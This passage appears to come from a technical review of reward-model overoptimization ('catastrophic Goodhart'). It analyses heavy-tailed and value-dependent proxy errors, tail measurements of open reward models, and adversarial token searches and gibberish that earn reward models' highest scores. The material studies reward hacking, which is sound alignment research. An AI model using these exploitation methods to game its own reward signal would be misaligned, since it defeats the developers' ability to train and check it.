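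They tested the method with four reward models on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tasks, with n up to 1,024. As n grew, Best-of-n typically improved and then declined, and InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true values than InferenceTimePessimism without the later decline of Best-of-n.

We can learn little from these results about heavy-tailed error in the sense used here, because Hsu and colleagues scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score close to 1. A reward model that gave extremely high scores to very few answers would tend to count as light-tailed, and their method would then select more aggressively. They also warn that the Hill estimator is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

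The table compares the methods when the true value is normally distributed and the error is independent of it. The light-tailed error is normal, and the heavy-tailed error is a power law with finite variance. The results in the last column hold for any error, including one that depends on the true value.

| Method | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error | Limit under any error |
|---|---|---|---|
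| Best-of-n | True value rises without limit as n grows | True value rises, then returns to its starting level | No answer becomes more than n times likelier |
| Quantilizer | True value rises without limit as q shrinks | True value rises, then returns to its starting level | No answer becomes more than 1/q times likelier |
| KL penalty | True value rises without limit as β falls | No best policy exists at any β | True value rises by at most √(2 · KL) standard deviations |
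| Chi-squared penalty | True value rises without limit as β falls | A best policy exists at every β, but its true gain vanishes as β goes to zero | No finite-variance quantity's average changes by more than √χ² standard deviations |

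## When error depends on true value

A reward model might give its most inflated scores to confidently wrong answers. Error would then depend on true value, so Theorems 4, 5 and 6, which cover the ideal policy under a KL penalty and selection by threshold, would not apply. Theorems 1 to 3 would still apply because they do not assume independence.

Theorem 2 limits losses as well as gains. If true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within one nat of the base policy can raise or lower average true value by at most 1.4. The limit on losses disappears if true value has a heavy lower tail, as it might if a few answers are disastrous. Theorem 1, applied to −V, then implies that some policies with almost no divergence from the base policy have arbitrarily low average true value.

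### What independence guarantees

When error is independent of true value, selecting answers by a score threshold cannot lower the average true value. The same is true of any optimizer that multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w(U) that never falls as the score U rises. A threshold uses weights of 0 and 1, and a KL penalty uses exp(U/β). The new average of the true value V is E[V · w(U)]/E[w(U)], provided both expectations are finite.

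To prove this, draw two answers with the same error x and true values v and v′. The better answer has the higher score and so at least as much weight, which means that

(v − v′) · (w(v + x) − w(v′ + x)) ≥ 0

Averaging over all such pairs shows that reweighting cannot lower the average true value among answers with error x. Under independence, that average is E[V] for every x before reweighting. Averaging over x then gives E[V · w(U)] ≥ E[V] · E[w(U)], so the overall average after reweighting is at least E[V]. Without independence, the answers with the largest errors might have an average true value of −5 before reweighting, and favoring high scores would shift weight towards them.

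The guarantee covers only optimizers that treat outputs with equal scores equally, which real training may not do. Suppose error and true value are independent standard normals. A policy that raises the mean error by 3 and lowers the mean true value by 1 gains 2 points of score for 5 nats of divergence. At the same divergence, the ideal policy would raise both means by about 2.2. The harmful policy is inefficient, but a training algorithm could still learn it if it finds errors more easily than improvements.

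The guarantee also does not need full independence. It holds whenever a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given score, or formally, whenever P(U > t | V = v) never falls as v rises. The average weight of an answer then never falls as its true value rises, and the argument about pairs works without holding the error fixed. The counterexamples below all violate this condition.

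### Unbiased error with light tails

One author wrote in the comments on the original forum post that they expected similar results under a much weaker assumption than independence. An obvious candidate is that the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of true value. Another comment gave a counterexample to this, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in a footnote.

In the counterexample, true value is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore noisy for ordinary answers and exact for unusually good or bad ones. About one answer in 10²³ scores above 10 because its true value is above 10, while about one in 2.3 million is ordinary and scores above 10 because of a large error, so practically every answer that scores above 10 is ordinary.

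The average true value among answers above the threshold goes to 1 as the threshold rises, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. An answer with true value 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass than one with true value 0, and under a normal tail this advantage grows as the threshold rises. The better answer is 12 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10 and about 64 billion times as likely to pass a threshold of 100. The answers that pass are therefore increasingly concentrated near the top of the noisy range.

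The table compares this example with one in which every answer has an independent normal error of variance 4. The averages come from numerical integration.

| Threshold | Average true value, noise only between −1 and 1 | Average true value, independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

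The weaker assumption is still not enough with the corrected limit, because the average never exceeds 1 at high thresholds, whereas it can grow without bound under independent noise. The only difference between the two columns is that the first proxy measures excellent answers more accurately. Under independence, excellent answers pass high thresholds partly because errors raise their scores too. The comment concluded that such successes are fragile and happen "for the wrong reason".

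The average true value always approaches the top of the noisy range, which can also be below the starting level. If only answers with true values between −3 and −2 have noisy scores, the average falls to −2, even though every error is unbiased and normal.

### Errors that favor the worst answers

An unbiased error can do unlimited harm. In an example from *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, true value v has density ½ · exp(−|v|). The error is zero for answers with v ≥ 0. For answers with v < 0, it is v² − v or −(v² − v) with equal probability, so an answer with true value −10 scores either 100 or −120.

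A good answer passes a threshold t only if its true value is at least t, and the probability of drawing such an answer is ½ · exp(−t). A bad answer passes if its true value is below −√t and its error is positive, which has probability ¼ · exp(−√t). The second probability shrinks far more slowly as t rises, so the average true value of the answers that pass falls from 0.7 at a threshold of 1 to −0.3 at 3, −6 at 25 and −11 at 100.

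The errors in this example grow rapidly as answers get worse. An exercise in the post is to find an example in which the error's variance is at most 1 at every true value. One solution is to make the large errors rare. For v below −1, each of the two errors occurs with probability 1/(2(v² − v)²), and the error is otherwise zero. The variance is then 1 for these answers and 0 for all others. Bad answers pass much less often than before, but still far more often than good ones when t is large. At a threshold of 100, nearly all answers that pass have true values below −10.

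El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even when the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, a result they call "infinite Goodhart". In their construction, true value V is at most 0, and −V is exponentially distributed with mean 1. When V = v, the error's density falls like 1/x^β, where β = 4 + 1/(1 − v). The exponent is 5 for the best answers and approaches 4 for the worst, so worse answers have errors with heavier tails. They then add some probability at a negative value and rescale, so that each error distribution has mean zero and the same variance. A developer who compared only the mean and variance of the errors would see no difference between good and bad answers.

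As the threshold t rises, the average true value of the answers that pass falls without limit, but extremely slowly. An answer with true value −s occurs with density exp(−s) and passes with a probability of roughly t^−(3 + 1/(1 + s)). The product of the two is largest when 1 + s is about √(ln t), so the average falls only about as fast as √(ln t) grows. If the error is as spread out as the true value, the answers that pass a threshold of a million average about −3.5, compared with −1 before selection, and fewer than one answer in 10²⁰ passes.

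El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a more natural way for the worst answers to have the largest errors. The harm an answer can do may have a long tail even if its score does not. For example, an answer that scores 10 but has a true value of −1,000 has an error of 1,010. The upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of true value, so error and true value cannot be independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this discussion somewhat speculative and note that their theorems for independent errors do not cover this case.

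In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm, error depends on true value. The algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already seen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm and predicted the satisfaction each would produce over 100 rounds, using a model of the user that underestimates the drift. Predicted and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest predicted satisfaction, 61,099, produced an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best version produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

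### Correlated normals

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* links to a prediction market on whether anyone will strengthen its results or prove something about the case without independence. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze two such cases. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. At high thresholds,

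E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value has the larger variance, which makes the fraction always positive, so average true value rises without limit as the score increases. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of score adds, on average, 0.80 points of true value if true value and error are independent, 0.73 if their covariance is 0.2, and 0.94 if it is −0.2. They conclude that negative covariance improves average true value.

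That conclusion depends on holding the threshold fixed. Negative covariance also makes high scores rarer, so a smaller share of them passes the same threshold. If a developer instead keeps the top 1%, the order reverses, and the average true value is 2.49 with a covariance of 0.2, 2.38 under independence and 2.31 with a covariance of −0.2.

The gain requires only that a + c is positive, which can fail if the error has a larger variance than true value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average. The proxy then has a correlation of −0.35 with true value among ordinary answers, so even a crude check would reveal the problem. If the proxy and true value are jointly normal, the proxy cannot work well on ordinary answers and fail on extreme ones.

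Majka and El-Mhamdi state more generally that dependence does not change the outcome when true value and error are both light-tailed. The example where noise is added only when true value is between −1 and 1 contradicts this, even under their condition on the variances. If the noise has variance 1.2 instead of 4, the error's overall variance is 0.82, less than that of true value, and the average true value still goes to 1.

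### An exponential goal with power-law error

In their second case, true value is exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible value is 0. Taking the error's scale as 1, an answer with true value v has an error above x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v · (xᵏ − 1)) for x ≥ 1

The closer v is to zero, the more slowly this probability falls, so the answers with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors. Averaged over all answers, the error has the tail 1/xᵏ. Among answers with an error above t, true value is again exponential, but with mean 1/tᵏ. At high thresholds, nearly all the answers that pass do so because of their error, so their average true value is also about 1/tᵏ, and optimizing the proxy drives true value to its minimum.

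Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize that the average true value falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail, meaning a larger k. At a threshold of 100, the average is about 0.0001 for k = 2 and 0.000001 for k = 3. But that threshold keeps one answer in 10,000 when k = 2 and one in a million when k = 3, so the average is about equal to the fraction kept in both cases. Changing k stretches or compresses the errors without changing which answers have the largest ones, so a developer who keeps one answer in a million gets an average true value of about 0.000001 with either k.

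Light-tailed errors can also drive the goal to zero. An error with the tail exp(−x/2) does so when it is coupled to true value in the same way. It is enough that the worst answers have the largest errors and that those errors outgrow true value.

Even a heavy-tailed error can be harmless if it increases with true value. Suppose true value V is standard normal and the error is V³. The error is heavy-tailed because its tail falls roughly like exp(−x^(2/3)/2). But the proxy V + V³ always rises with V, so it ranks every answer correctly, and a higher threshold always selects better answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary lists a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error as harmful when independence is not assumed, but their example shows only that this combination can be harmful.

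Corollary 1 still applies to this perfect ranking. Some policies with almost no divergence have an enormous average score but almost no extra true value, because they give extremely good answers extremely rarely. The existence of such policies does not imply that high-scoring answers are bad.

### Objections to assuming independence

Leo Gao, who led a 2023 study of overoptimization in reward models, commented on the original forum post that dependence between error and true value seemed to him a much more likely cause of catastrophic Goodhart than independent heavy-tailed noise. This comment does not settle whether such dependence explains the curves in his study.

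Another commenter argued that people usually worry that a proxy that works in the domain where they chose it will fail in others. A smile on a human-looking face normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more lifelike replicas than people. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains extremely skilled manipulation. The commenter did not expect the resulting errors to behave like independent noise.

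Such a change of domain could do harm. Suppose, for example, that an expert rates ordinary proposals perfectly, and their true values are standard normal. One proposal in a million is manipulative, with a true value of −3 and a rating of 6. About one proposal in 31,000 is rated above 4, and the average true value of these is 4.0. About one in 780,000 is rated above 5. Most of these are manipulative, and their average true value is −1.2. The error takes only two values, 0 and 9, so the harm doesn't come from a heavy tail in the usual sense.

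A third commenter suggested that independence is plausible when people make small changes to a complex system they understand well. Small changes have roughly additive effects, and careful analysis can account for most of what links the error to the goal. This reasoning no longer applies under strong optimization, which goes beyond such changes.

Kwa and colleagues listed independence among their unrealistic assumptions. Ambitious or complicated plans probably have both more variable effects and less reliable ratings. Replying to the reader who objected to the word "catastrophic", one author explained that they had set out to study "regressional" Goodhart, the loss that arises because selecting for a high score also selects for error. Earlier work had already formalized proxies that conflict with the goal. In one such model, which Kwa and colleagues cite, several things people value compete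 for a limited budget, and an optimizer that is told about only some of them sacrifices the rest. The authors found it more interesting that optimization could fail even when error was independent of true value. To get a harmful result, they would have had to assume a particular dependence, and they could not think of a simple one.

This reply justifies assuming independence to isolate one cause of failure, but it doesn't make the reassuring theorems safe to rely on. Someone who expects dependence to make matters worse can still accept Theorem 5 as a warning, but has good reason to doubt that Theorems 4 and 6 describe any real reward model. Kwa and colleagues also concede that the obvious ways of weakening independence make the theorems false.

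### Conditions weaker than independence

When errors are much heavier-tailed than true value, answers with extreme scores are mostly answers with extreme errors. The true gain from optimizing the proxy then depends on how good those answers are on average. They are no better than average if error is independent of true value, but could be better or worse if it isn't. One author later gave the same account in a forum discussion, and doubted that an outcome whose value people had overestimated by ten trillion points would be especially good.

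For light-tailed errors, the proof of Theorem 6 still works if true value has a finite mean and no upper bound and two conditions replace independence:

- A better answer is at least as likely to pass every threshold.
- For every true value v there is a higher one, v′, such that P(U > t | V = v)/P(U > t | V = v′) → 0 as t → ∞.

The second condition makes survivors below any given level vanishingly rare compared with survivors above it. The first keeps the true values of those few low survivors from being low enough to pull the average down. The average true value therefore rises above every level, as in the original proof.

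These conditions allow the error's size and shape to vary with true value, but they are hard to check. A developer would need to know how often mediocre answers get extreme scores compared with excellent ones, but ordinary samples contain few extreme scores from either group.

The authors suggested that error depending on true value might sometimes help, because some very good plans are easier to evaluate. For example, a reviewer can check a formal proof efficiently. But the proxy also measures the best answers perfectly in the example where only answers with true values between −1 and 1 have noise. Accurate scores for excellent answers do not help if mediocre answers can still score higher by luck, so a proof checker would also have to reject bad proofs reliably.

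## Sampling the scores of open reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models to see whether the scores had heavy or light tails. One was a small OpenAssistant model built on the language model Pythia 1.4B. The other was Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized model from Berkeley. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

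The study used three sets of scores:

- the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token chosen uniformly at random
- Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences of the same length
- Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 7B-chat wrote after a start of five random tokens

The tail of the score distribution depends on both the reward model and the base policy, because the base policy determines how often each score occurs. No developer would start RLHF from a policy that writes random tokens. Llama's text is the closest of the three to real use, so Kwa and colleagues give it more weight. But it still differs from ordinary RLHF, in which the model answers a user's prompt.

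### Probability plots

A normal probability plot compares a sample of scores with a normal distribution by plotting each score against the value at the same percentile of a standard normal. Normal scores fall on a straight line. If the top scores are higher than a normal distribution would produce, the right-hand end of the plot bends upwards.

An exponential probability plot uses the percentiles of an exponential distribution instead, so a straight line marks the boundary between light and heavy tails. The plot bends downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues plotted only the upper half of the scores this way.

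| Sample | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia model, random tokens | Roughly straight | – | – |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal | Unclear, with one outlier | About 0.20 over part of the plot |
| Starling, Llama's text | Roughly straight | Bends downwards | Never settles |

The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores for Llama's text therefore look light-tailed. These Starling scores also skew left, so their longer tail is among the low scores, which optimization avoids.

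Starling's scores for random tokens are harder to interpret. They are slightly skewed to the right, and the highest score lies apart from the rest on the exponential plot. That outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail, because samples from an exponential distribution can also have a large gap between their two highest values. This gap is exponentially distributed with the same scale as the original distribution, so it exceeds three times that scale in one sample in 20.

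### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator measures how heavy a power-law tail is. If the tail function is proportional to 1/x^α, then among values x above a high level u, the logarithm of x/u is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The estimator averages this logarithm over the k highest scores, using the next score down as the level:

H(k) = (1/k) · the sum of ln(xᵢ/xₖ₊₁) for i = 1 to k

Here x₁ is the highest score, x₂ the second highest, and so on. For a power law, the standard error is about H/√k.

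The analyst plots H(k) against k and looks for a range where it stays level. The estimate is noisy at small k, and at large k it includes ordinary scores that do not follow the power law, which Hsu and colleagues warn can bias it substantially. If the tail is a power law, H(k) levels off at 1/α, so the value of 0.20 for Starling on random tokens would mean a heavy tail of about 1/x⁵.

Kwa and colleagues nevertheless describe this plot as consistent with a light tail, which is defensible because light-tailed samples can give similar values. The table shows approximate Hill estimates for 30,000 draws from three distributions, calculated from the distributions' formulas.

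| Highest scores used (k) | Standard normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Power law, 1/x⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The estimate for the exponential distribution passes through 0.20 at about k = 470. Only its slow drift with k distinguishes it from the estimate for the power law, and the noise grows as k falls. At k = 30, the two estimates differ by about two standard errors.

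With a finite sample, the estimate also depends on where zero falls on the score scale, even though the true index of a power law does not. Subtracting 2 from every exponential draw raises the estimate at k = 100 from 0.15 to 0.22. A reward model that learns from comparisons between answers has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every score leaves every comparison unchanged.

Even a perfect power law would be hard to recognize in this sample. With a tail of 1/x⁵, the highest of 30,000 draws is typically only about three times the 300th highest. Many curves look like power laws over such a short range, so the shape of Starling's tail on random tokens remains an open question.

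### From the proxy to the error

These plots show the proxy U, but the assumptions in Theorems 4, 5 and 6 are about the error X. Kwa and colleagues call a light-tailed proxy "a strong indication" that the error is light-tailed too. They say true value and error could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed, but they consider this unusual.

If error and true value are independent, the proxy cannot hide a heavy upper tail in the error. Let m be the median of the true value V. Whenever V is at least m and X exceeds x, the proxy exceeds x + m. Under independence, this happens with at least half the probability that X exceeds x, so

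P(X > x) ≤ 2 · P(U > x + m)

Therefore, if the proxy has a light upper tail, the error must have one too. The same argument with V and X exchanged shows that true value must also have a light upper tail.

The heavy tails of error and true value can cancel in the score only if the two are dependent. They do cancel in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case, where the harm of answers has a long tail but their scores do not. The error is then heavy-tailed, but this can't be detected from the scores. Theorem 1 does not show that such a proxy can be raised while staying close to the base policy. But if the most harmful answers also score slightly above average, a policy that favors them could do great damage while moving very little from the base policy.

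To detect this, someone has to judge the answers directly, and judging the base policy's ordinary answers may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model's accuracy on its training answers does not guarantee accuracy on an optimized policy's answers.

A heavy-tailed proxy would be equally inconclusive about the error, since the heavy tail could come from true value.

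### Heavy over what range

Any real reward model has a maximum possible score, so its scores can only be what Kwa and colleagues call "effectively heavy-tailed", meaning that they are heavy-tailed over their range and can get large enough. How large they must get depends on what scores optimization can reach.

A Pareto distribution with tail function 1/x³ becomes light-tailed by definition if all scores above 1,000 are removed, because it then has a maximum. But a policy can still raise the chance of a score above 100 from one in a million to one in ten. This raises the mean from 1.5 to about 16 with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, almost exactly as it would without the cut-off. A cut-off at 5, by contrast, would keep the mean at or below 5 for every policy.

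The cut-off restores Theorem 2's guarantee that the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. But at any fixed divergence, a high enough cut-off makes little difference. A developer therefore needs to know the shape of the tail as far out as training might push the policy.

### What 16,000 answers can rule out

A sample of 16,000 can miss rare events. An event with a probability of 0.0002 has a 4% chance of never occurring in that many draws, and anything rarer can easily go unseen.

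Optimization can reach much rarer answers than sampling can. A policy that gives only answers from a set with base probability q, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the base policy. At 20 nats, q is about two in a billion, and a developer would need about 1.5 billion draws from the base policy to have a 95% chance of seeing one such answer. A set with a base probability of 1 in 16,000, which would turn up once on average in 16,000 draws, corresponds to 9.7 nats.

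A policy can reach even rarer answers if it uses them only occasionally. If it draws 1% of its answers from the rare set and the rest from the base policy, a KL divergence of 20 nats is enough for a set with a base probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁷¹. No feasible amount of sampling could find that set, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for inputs with very high scores.

The reward model in the earlier example has a fault that adds 1,000 points to one answer in a million. A sample of 16,000 answers would include a faulty one only 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of samples, the plots would show a normal distribution. Yet with a budget of 10 nats, an ideal optimizer would give faulty answers most of the time.

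### Extrapolating a fitted tail

A statistician might try to fill the gap by fitting a curve to the highest observed scores and extending it. Extreme-value theory, which deals with floods, storms and other record events, provides the curve. For most familiar distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets the kind of tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with index 1/ξ, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a finite maximum.

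Suppose the curve is exactly right and a developer fits it to the top 1% of 16,000 scores, or 160 scores. If the estimate of ξ is zero, its standard error is about 0.08. The table gives the score that the base policy would exceed with a probability of two in a billion, for different values of ξ within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Shape ξ | Distance above the threshold, in units of σ |
|---|---|
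| −0.16 | 6 |
| −0.08 | 9 |
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.08 | 30 |
| 0.16 | 67 |

The data are thus compatible with both a tail that has almost ended and a power law that extends more than ten times as far.

A larger sample would narrow this range but not remove the problem, because the curve is only an approximation at any finite threshold. For a normal distribution the approximation improves slowly, as Yano and colleagues point out in their analysis of best-of-n. If we choose ξ and σ to match the mean and variance of the excesses in a normal distribution's top 1%, we get ξ of about −0.09. The fitted curve therefore ends at 6.3 standard deviations, although a normal distribution has no maximum.

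Even the exact limiting value of ξ might not be enough to tell whether the tail is heavy, because this value is zero for the light-tailed normal and exponential distributions and also for the heavy-tailed lognormal.

The most serious difficulty is that the highest scores may have a different cause from the scores in the sample. Ordinary variation in quality and style may produce the top 1%, while a fault in the reward model produces the top billionth. In that case, a curve fitted to the top 1% would not describe the top billionth. For the same reason, Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite set of answers can guarantee that best-of-n will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the set.

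### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The two reward models in the 2024 study are now old and small. Several later papers have examined the scores of newer models, usually to justify an assumption about best-of-n or a related method.

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that the scores of many answers to one prompt form two overlapping normal distributions, a pattern that held for three reward models. The published plots show 1,024 answers to each of nine grade-school math problems.
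- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) finds that a Skywork reward model's scores on competition math are skewed and have several peaks, but that a normal curve fits the top 20% closely.
- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plots 8,192 scores for each of four chat prompts. None of the four distributions is normal, and all have a longer lower tail. These scores come from a "gold" reward model, which stands in for true value, so they describe V and not the proxy.

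*Sample, Don't Search* suggests that the scores have two peaks because reward models learn to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The paper also suggests that each peak looks normal because a neural network adds up billions of random quantities, so the central limit theorem applies. But that theorem describes the middle of a sum's distribution much better than its far tail, and it isn't guaranteed to hold when the quantities depend on one another, as those inside a network do.

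The close fit to the top 20% is also weaker evidence of the tail's shape than it seems, because over a limited range the upper end of a normal curve with a very low mean looks almost the same as an exponential tail. The paper uses the fit to predict scores at larger sample sizes, which is the kind of extrapolation that extreme-value statisticians warn against.

In the most detailed measurements, Yano and colleagues fitted nine distributions to the scores that six recent reward models gave to Pythia 12B's answers to math problems, and tested each fit problem by problem. For the incorrect answers scored by Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, the normal distribution passed the test on 23% of problems and the Student-t distribution, which allows power-law tails, on 27%. A skewed normal distribution passed on 43%, and the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, passed on none.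 The scores therefore departed from normality mainly through skewness, with little sign of heavy tails.

The skew was also mostly favorable. Yano and colleagues compared the lengths of the upper and lower tails for each of six reward models on three sets of answers, treating correct and incorrect answers separately. The upper tail was shorter in 26 of 36 comparisons, but for incorrect answers by Pythia 12B it was longer with four of the six reward models.

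Yano and colleagues had 10,000 answers per problem, but the likelihoods they report imply that each fit to incorrect answers used only about 300 answers. Such a fit gives little information about scores rarer than one in 300, so these results don't extend as far into the tail as the 2024 sample does.

Hsu and colleagues report heavy tails in some reward scores, but they use the term in a different sense. They apply the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − score), which measures how tightly the best scores cluster near the maximum of 1.

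None of these works finds a heavy upper tail in the sense relevant to Theorem 1, but none samples far enough to rule one out. No one appears to have published comparable tail measurements for language-model judges, rubric-based scores, or the rewards of agents on long tasks. The 2024 result is evidence about two early open models, so it should not reassure anyone about these newer kinds of reward.

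### Measuring the error directly

A light-tailed proxy has still failed in practice. Gui and colleagues found that accuracy on code fell as soon as n exceeded 1 with three reward models, including Starling 7B. By n = 32, accuracy had dropped by 16.5 percentage points. This result doesn't contradict the 2024 plots, because the reward models scored programs by other language models rather than Llama's short texts, but it shows that those plots are weak evidence of whether high-scoring answers are good.

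Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the highest scores, without using correctness, could predict where limiting n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the spread achieved 0.36, with a margin of error that includes 0.5. Their measure based on the correctness of the top-scoring answers achieved 0.98.

For problems with checkable answers, one recommended method is to look at the scores of incorrect answers alone. If correctness is all that matters, these answers have the same true value, so differences between their scores are differences in error. A developer can plot the logarithm of the share of incorrect answers that score above x against x. An exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail gives a curve that keeps getting steeper, and a heavy tail gives a curve that flattens out.

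This plot measures the error, whereas the 2024 study measured only the proxy. It also works when error depends on correctness, if the developer makes a separate plot for correct answers. But like any other sample, it shows nothing beyond the highest score the developer has seen.

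## Rare inputs with very high scores

Kwa and colleagues used an automated search over tokens to find short, high-scoring strings for Starling 7B-alpha that sampling would miss. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.2377, while Llama 7B-chat's own text averaged about −0.33.

Under Llama, this string has a log-probability of about −1,340, or one chance in 10⁵⁸². If the string used all 133 tokens that the search allowed, that is about 10 nats per token. Tokens drawn uniformly from Llama's 32,000-token vocabulary would come to 10.4 nats each, so the string is almost as improbable as random noise.

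### Errors far from the training data

The sample answers that a reward model learns from hardly constrain its scores for very different texts, which depend partly on accidents of training.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. For ordinary answers, a weighted difference between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). For answers selected by a search for high scores from the first model and low scores from the second, the correlation was −0.70. The second model was usually right about these answers, so the first model's high scores were largely accidents of its training.

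A text can be unfamiliar to a reward model and still score low. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scored random tokens with a Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The random tokens averaged −3.4, whereas GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. But there are about 10⁵⁹⁹ strings of 133 tokens, so even if only a tiny fraction score highly, an optimizer still has a vast number to find.

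### Score per nat

Suppose a policy copies the base policy, except that it gives one rare input a fraction α of the time. Let S be the amount by which the input's score exceeds the base policy's average, and let L be minus the input's log-probability under the base policy. The average score rises by αS. The input's probability rises from exp(−L) to about α, so for small α

KL ≈ α(ln α + L)

The remaining answers change this by only about −α, which is negligible when L is large. Under a penalty of β per nat, using the input therefore pays only if

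S > β(L + ln α)

A smaller α makes this condition easier to meet but also reduces the gain. Setting the derivative of the gain minus the penalty to zero gives the best choice:

α/(1 − α) = exp(S/β − L)

When S = βL, the policy should use the input half the time. If S/β is 10 nats below L, it should use the input less than once in 20,000 answers. A rare input therefore matters only when its excess score per nat, S/L, is at least about β.

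If many inputs share a fault, L is minus the logarithm of their combined probability. For the set of all answers that score above s, L is −ln P(U > s), so the shape of the tail determines the score per nat, s/L. The table gives this ratio for three score distributions.

| Score s | Standard normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Power law, 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1 | 7.2 |
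| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 1 | 48 |

The score gained per nat of KL divergence grows without limit only under a heavy tail, so no KL penalty weight β is large enough to stop a policy from exploiting the errors in a heavy-tailed proxy. Under a normal tail, the rarest inputs give the least score per nat.

Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that outputs their best string 1% of the time and otherwise copies Llama. Its divergence from Llama is 0.01 × (1,339.70 − 4.61), or 13.35 nats, and they report a gain of 0.02571. They print Llama's average score as 0.3329, but the gain is correct only if the average is −0.3329, which makes S about 2.57. The policy therefore gains about 0.002 points per nat.

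This gain is far smaller than another method could achieve with the same divergence. Keeping only the best-scoring answer in about 630,000 also produces a divergence of 13.35 nats. If Starling's scores for Llama's text are normally distributed, as the sample suggested, that would raise the average score by 4.9 standard deviations.

The string would also be a poor choice under the penalties that developers use. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports training with β at 0.01 and 0.02, on scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.01, using the string 1% of the time would be worthwhile only if its excess score were above 13.4, about five times the excess the search found. This comparison is rough because Starling's scores are on a different scale.

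### Limits of the token search

The result is good evidence that this string is harmless under a KL penalty, but much weaker evidence about Starling's tail. Kwa and colleagues searched for about eight hours on one GPU and acknowledge that they could not search the whole space, so a heavy tail remains possible.

The search also maximized only the score, so it may have missed strings with lower scores but more ordinary wording that give more score per nat of KL divergence. The calculation assumes that the policy concentrates on a single string. If many strings score equally well, the policy can spread its answers across them with a smaller KL divergence.

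Tests on short strings may miss faults that appear only in long ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the first 1,792 tokens of high-scoring gibberish scored about 7 points on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30.

An input that is improbable under the base policy may also become probable during training. As the policy shifts towards texts that score slightly better, it starts to sample texts that it was previously very unlikely to produce, so training no longer has to find them by luck. A penalty measured from the base policy still includes the full L for each of these texts. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a search without a KL penalty started from outputs with an average score of −18 and ended with gibberish that averaged 44.

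### Extreme errors and common errors

That gibberish is a clear case of an extremely large error. All 800 outputs outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. If the gibberish is worth no more than random tokens, the reward model's score for it is about 47 points too high, more than twice the gap between random tokens and GPT-5's answers. Outputs from a second version of the search averaged 34 points. Against a Skywork reward model built on Qwen, the two versions' outputs averaged 17 and 15 points, compared with 8 for GPT-5's answers.

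For the tail to be heavy, such scores must grow faster than their negative log-probability, and Zhang and colleagues do not report log-probabilities. The highest-scoring gibberish beat GPT-5's average by 26 points. If its negative log-probability averages 10 nats per token, like the Starling string's, then over 2,048 tokens the gain is about 0.001 points per nat. But the gibberish is repetitive, and language models often give repetition high probability. At 1 nat per token, the gain would be 0.013 points per nat, enough to matter at β = 0.01.

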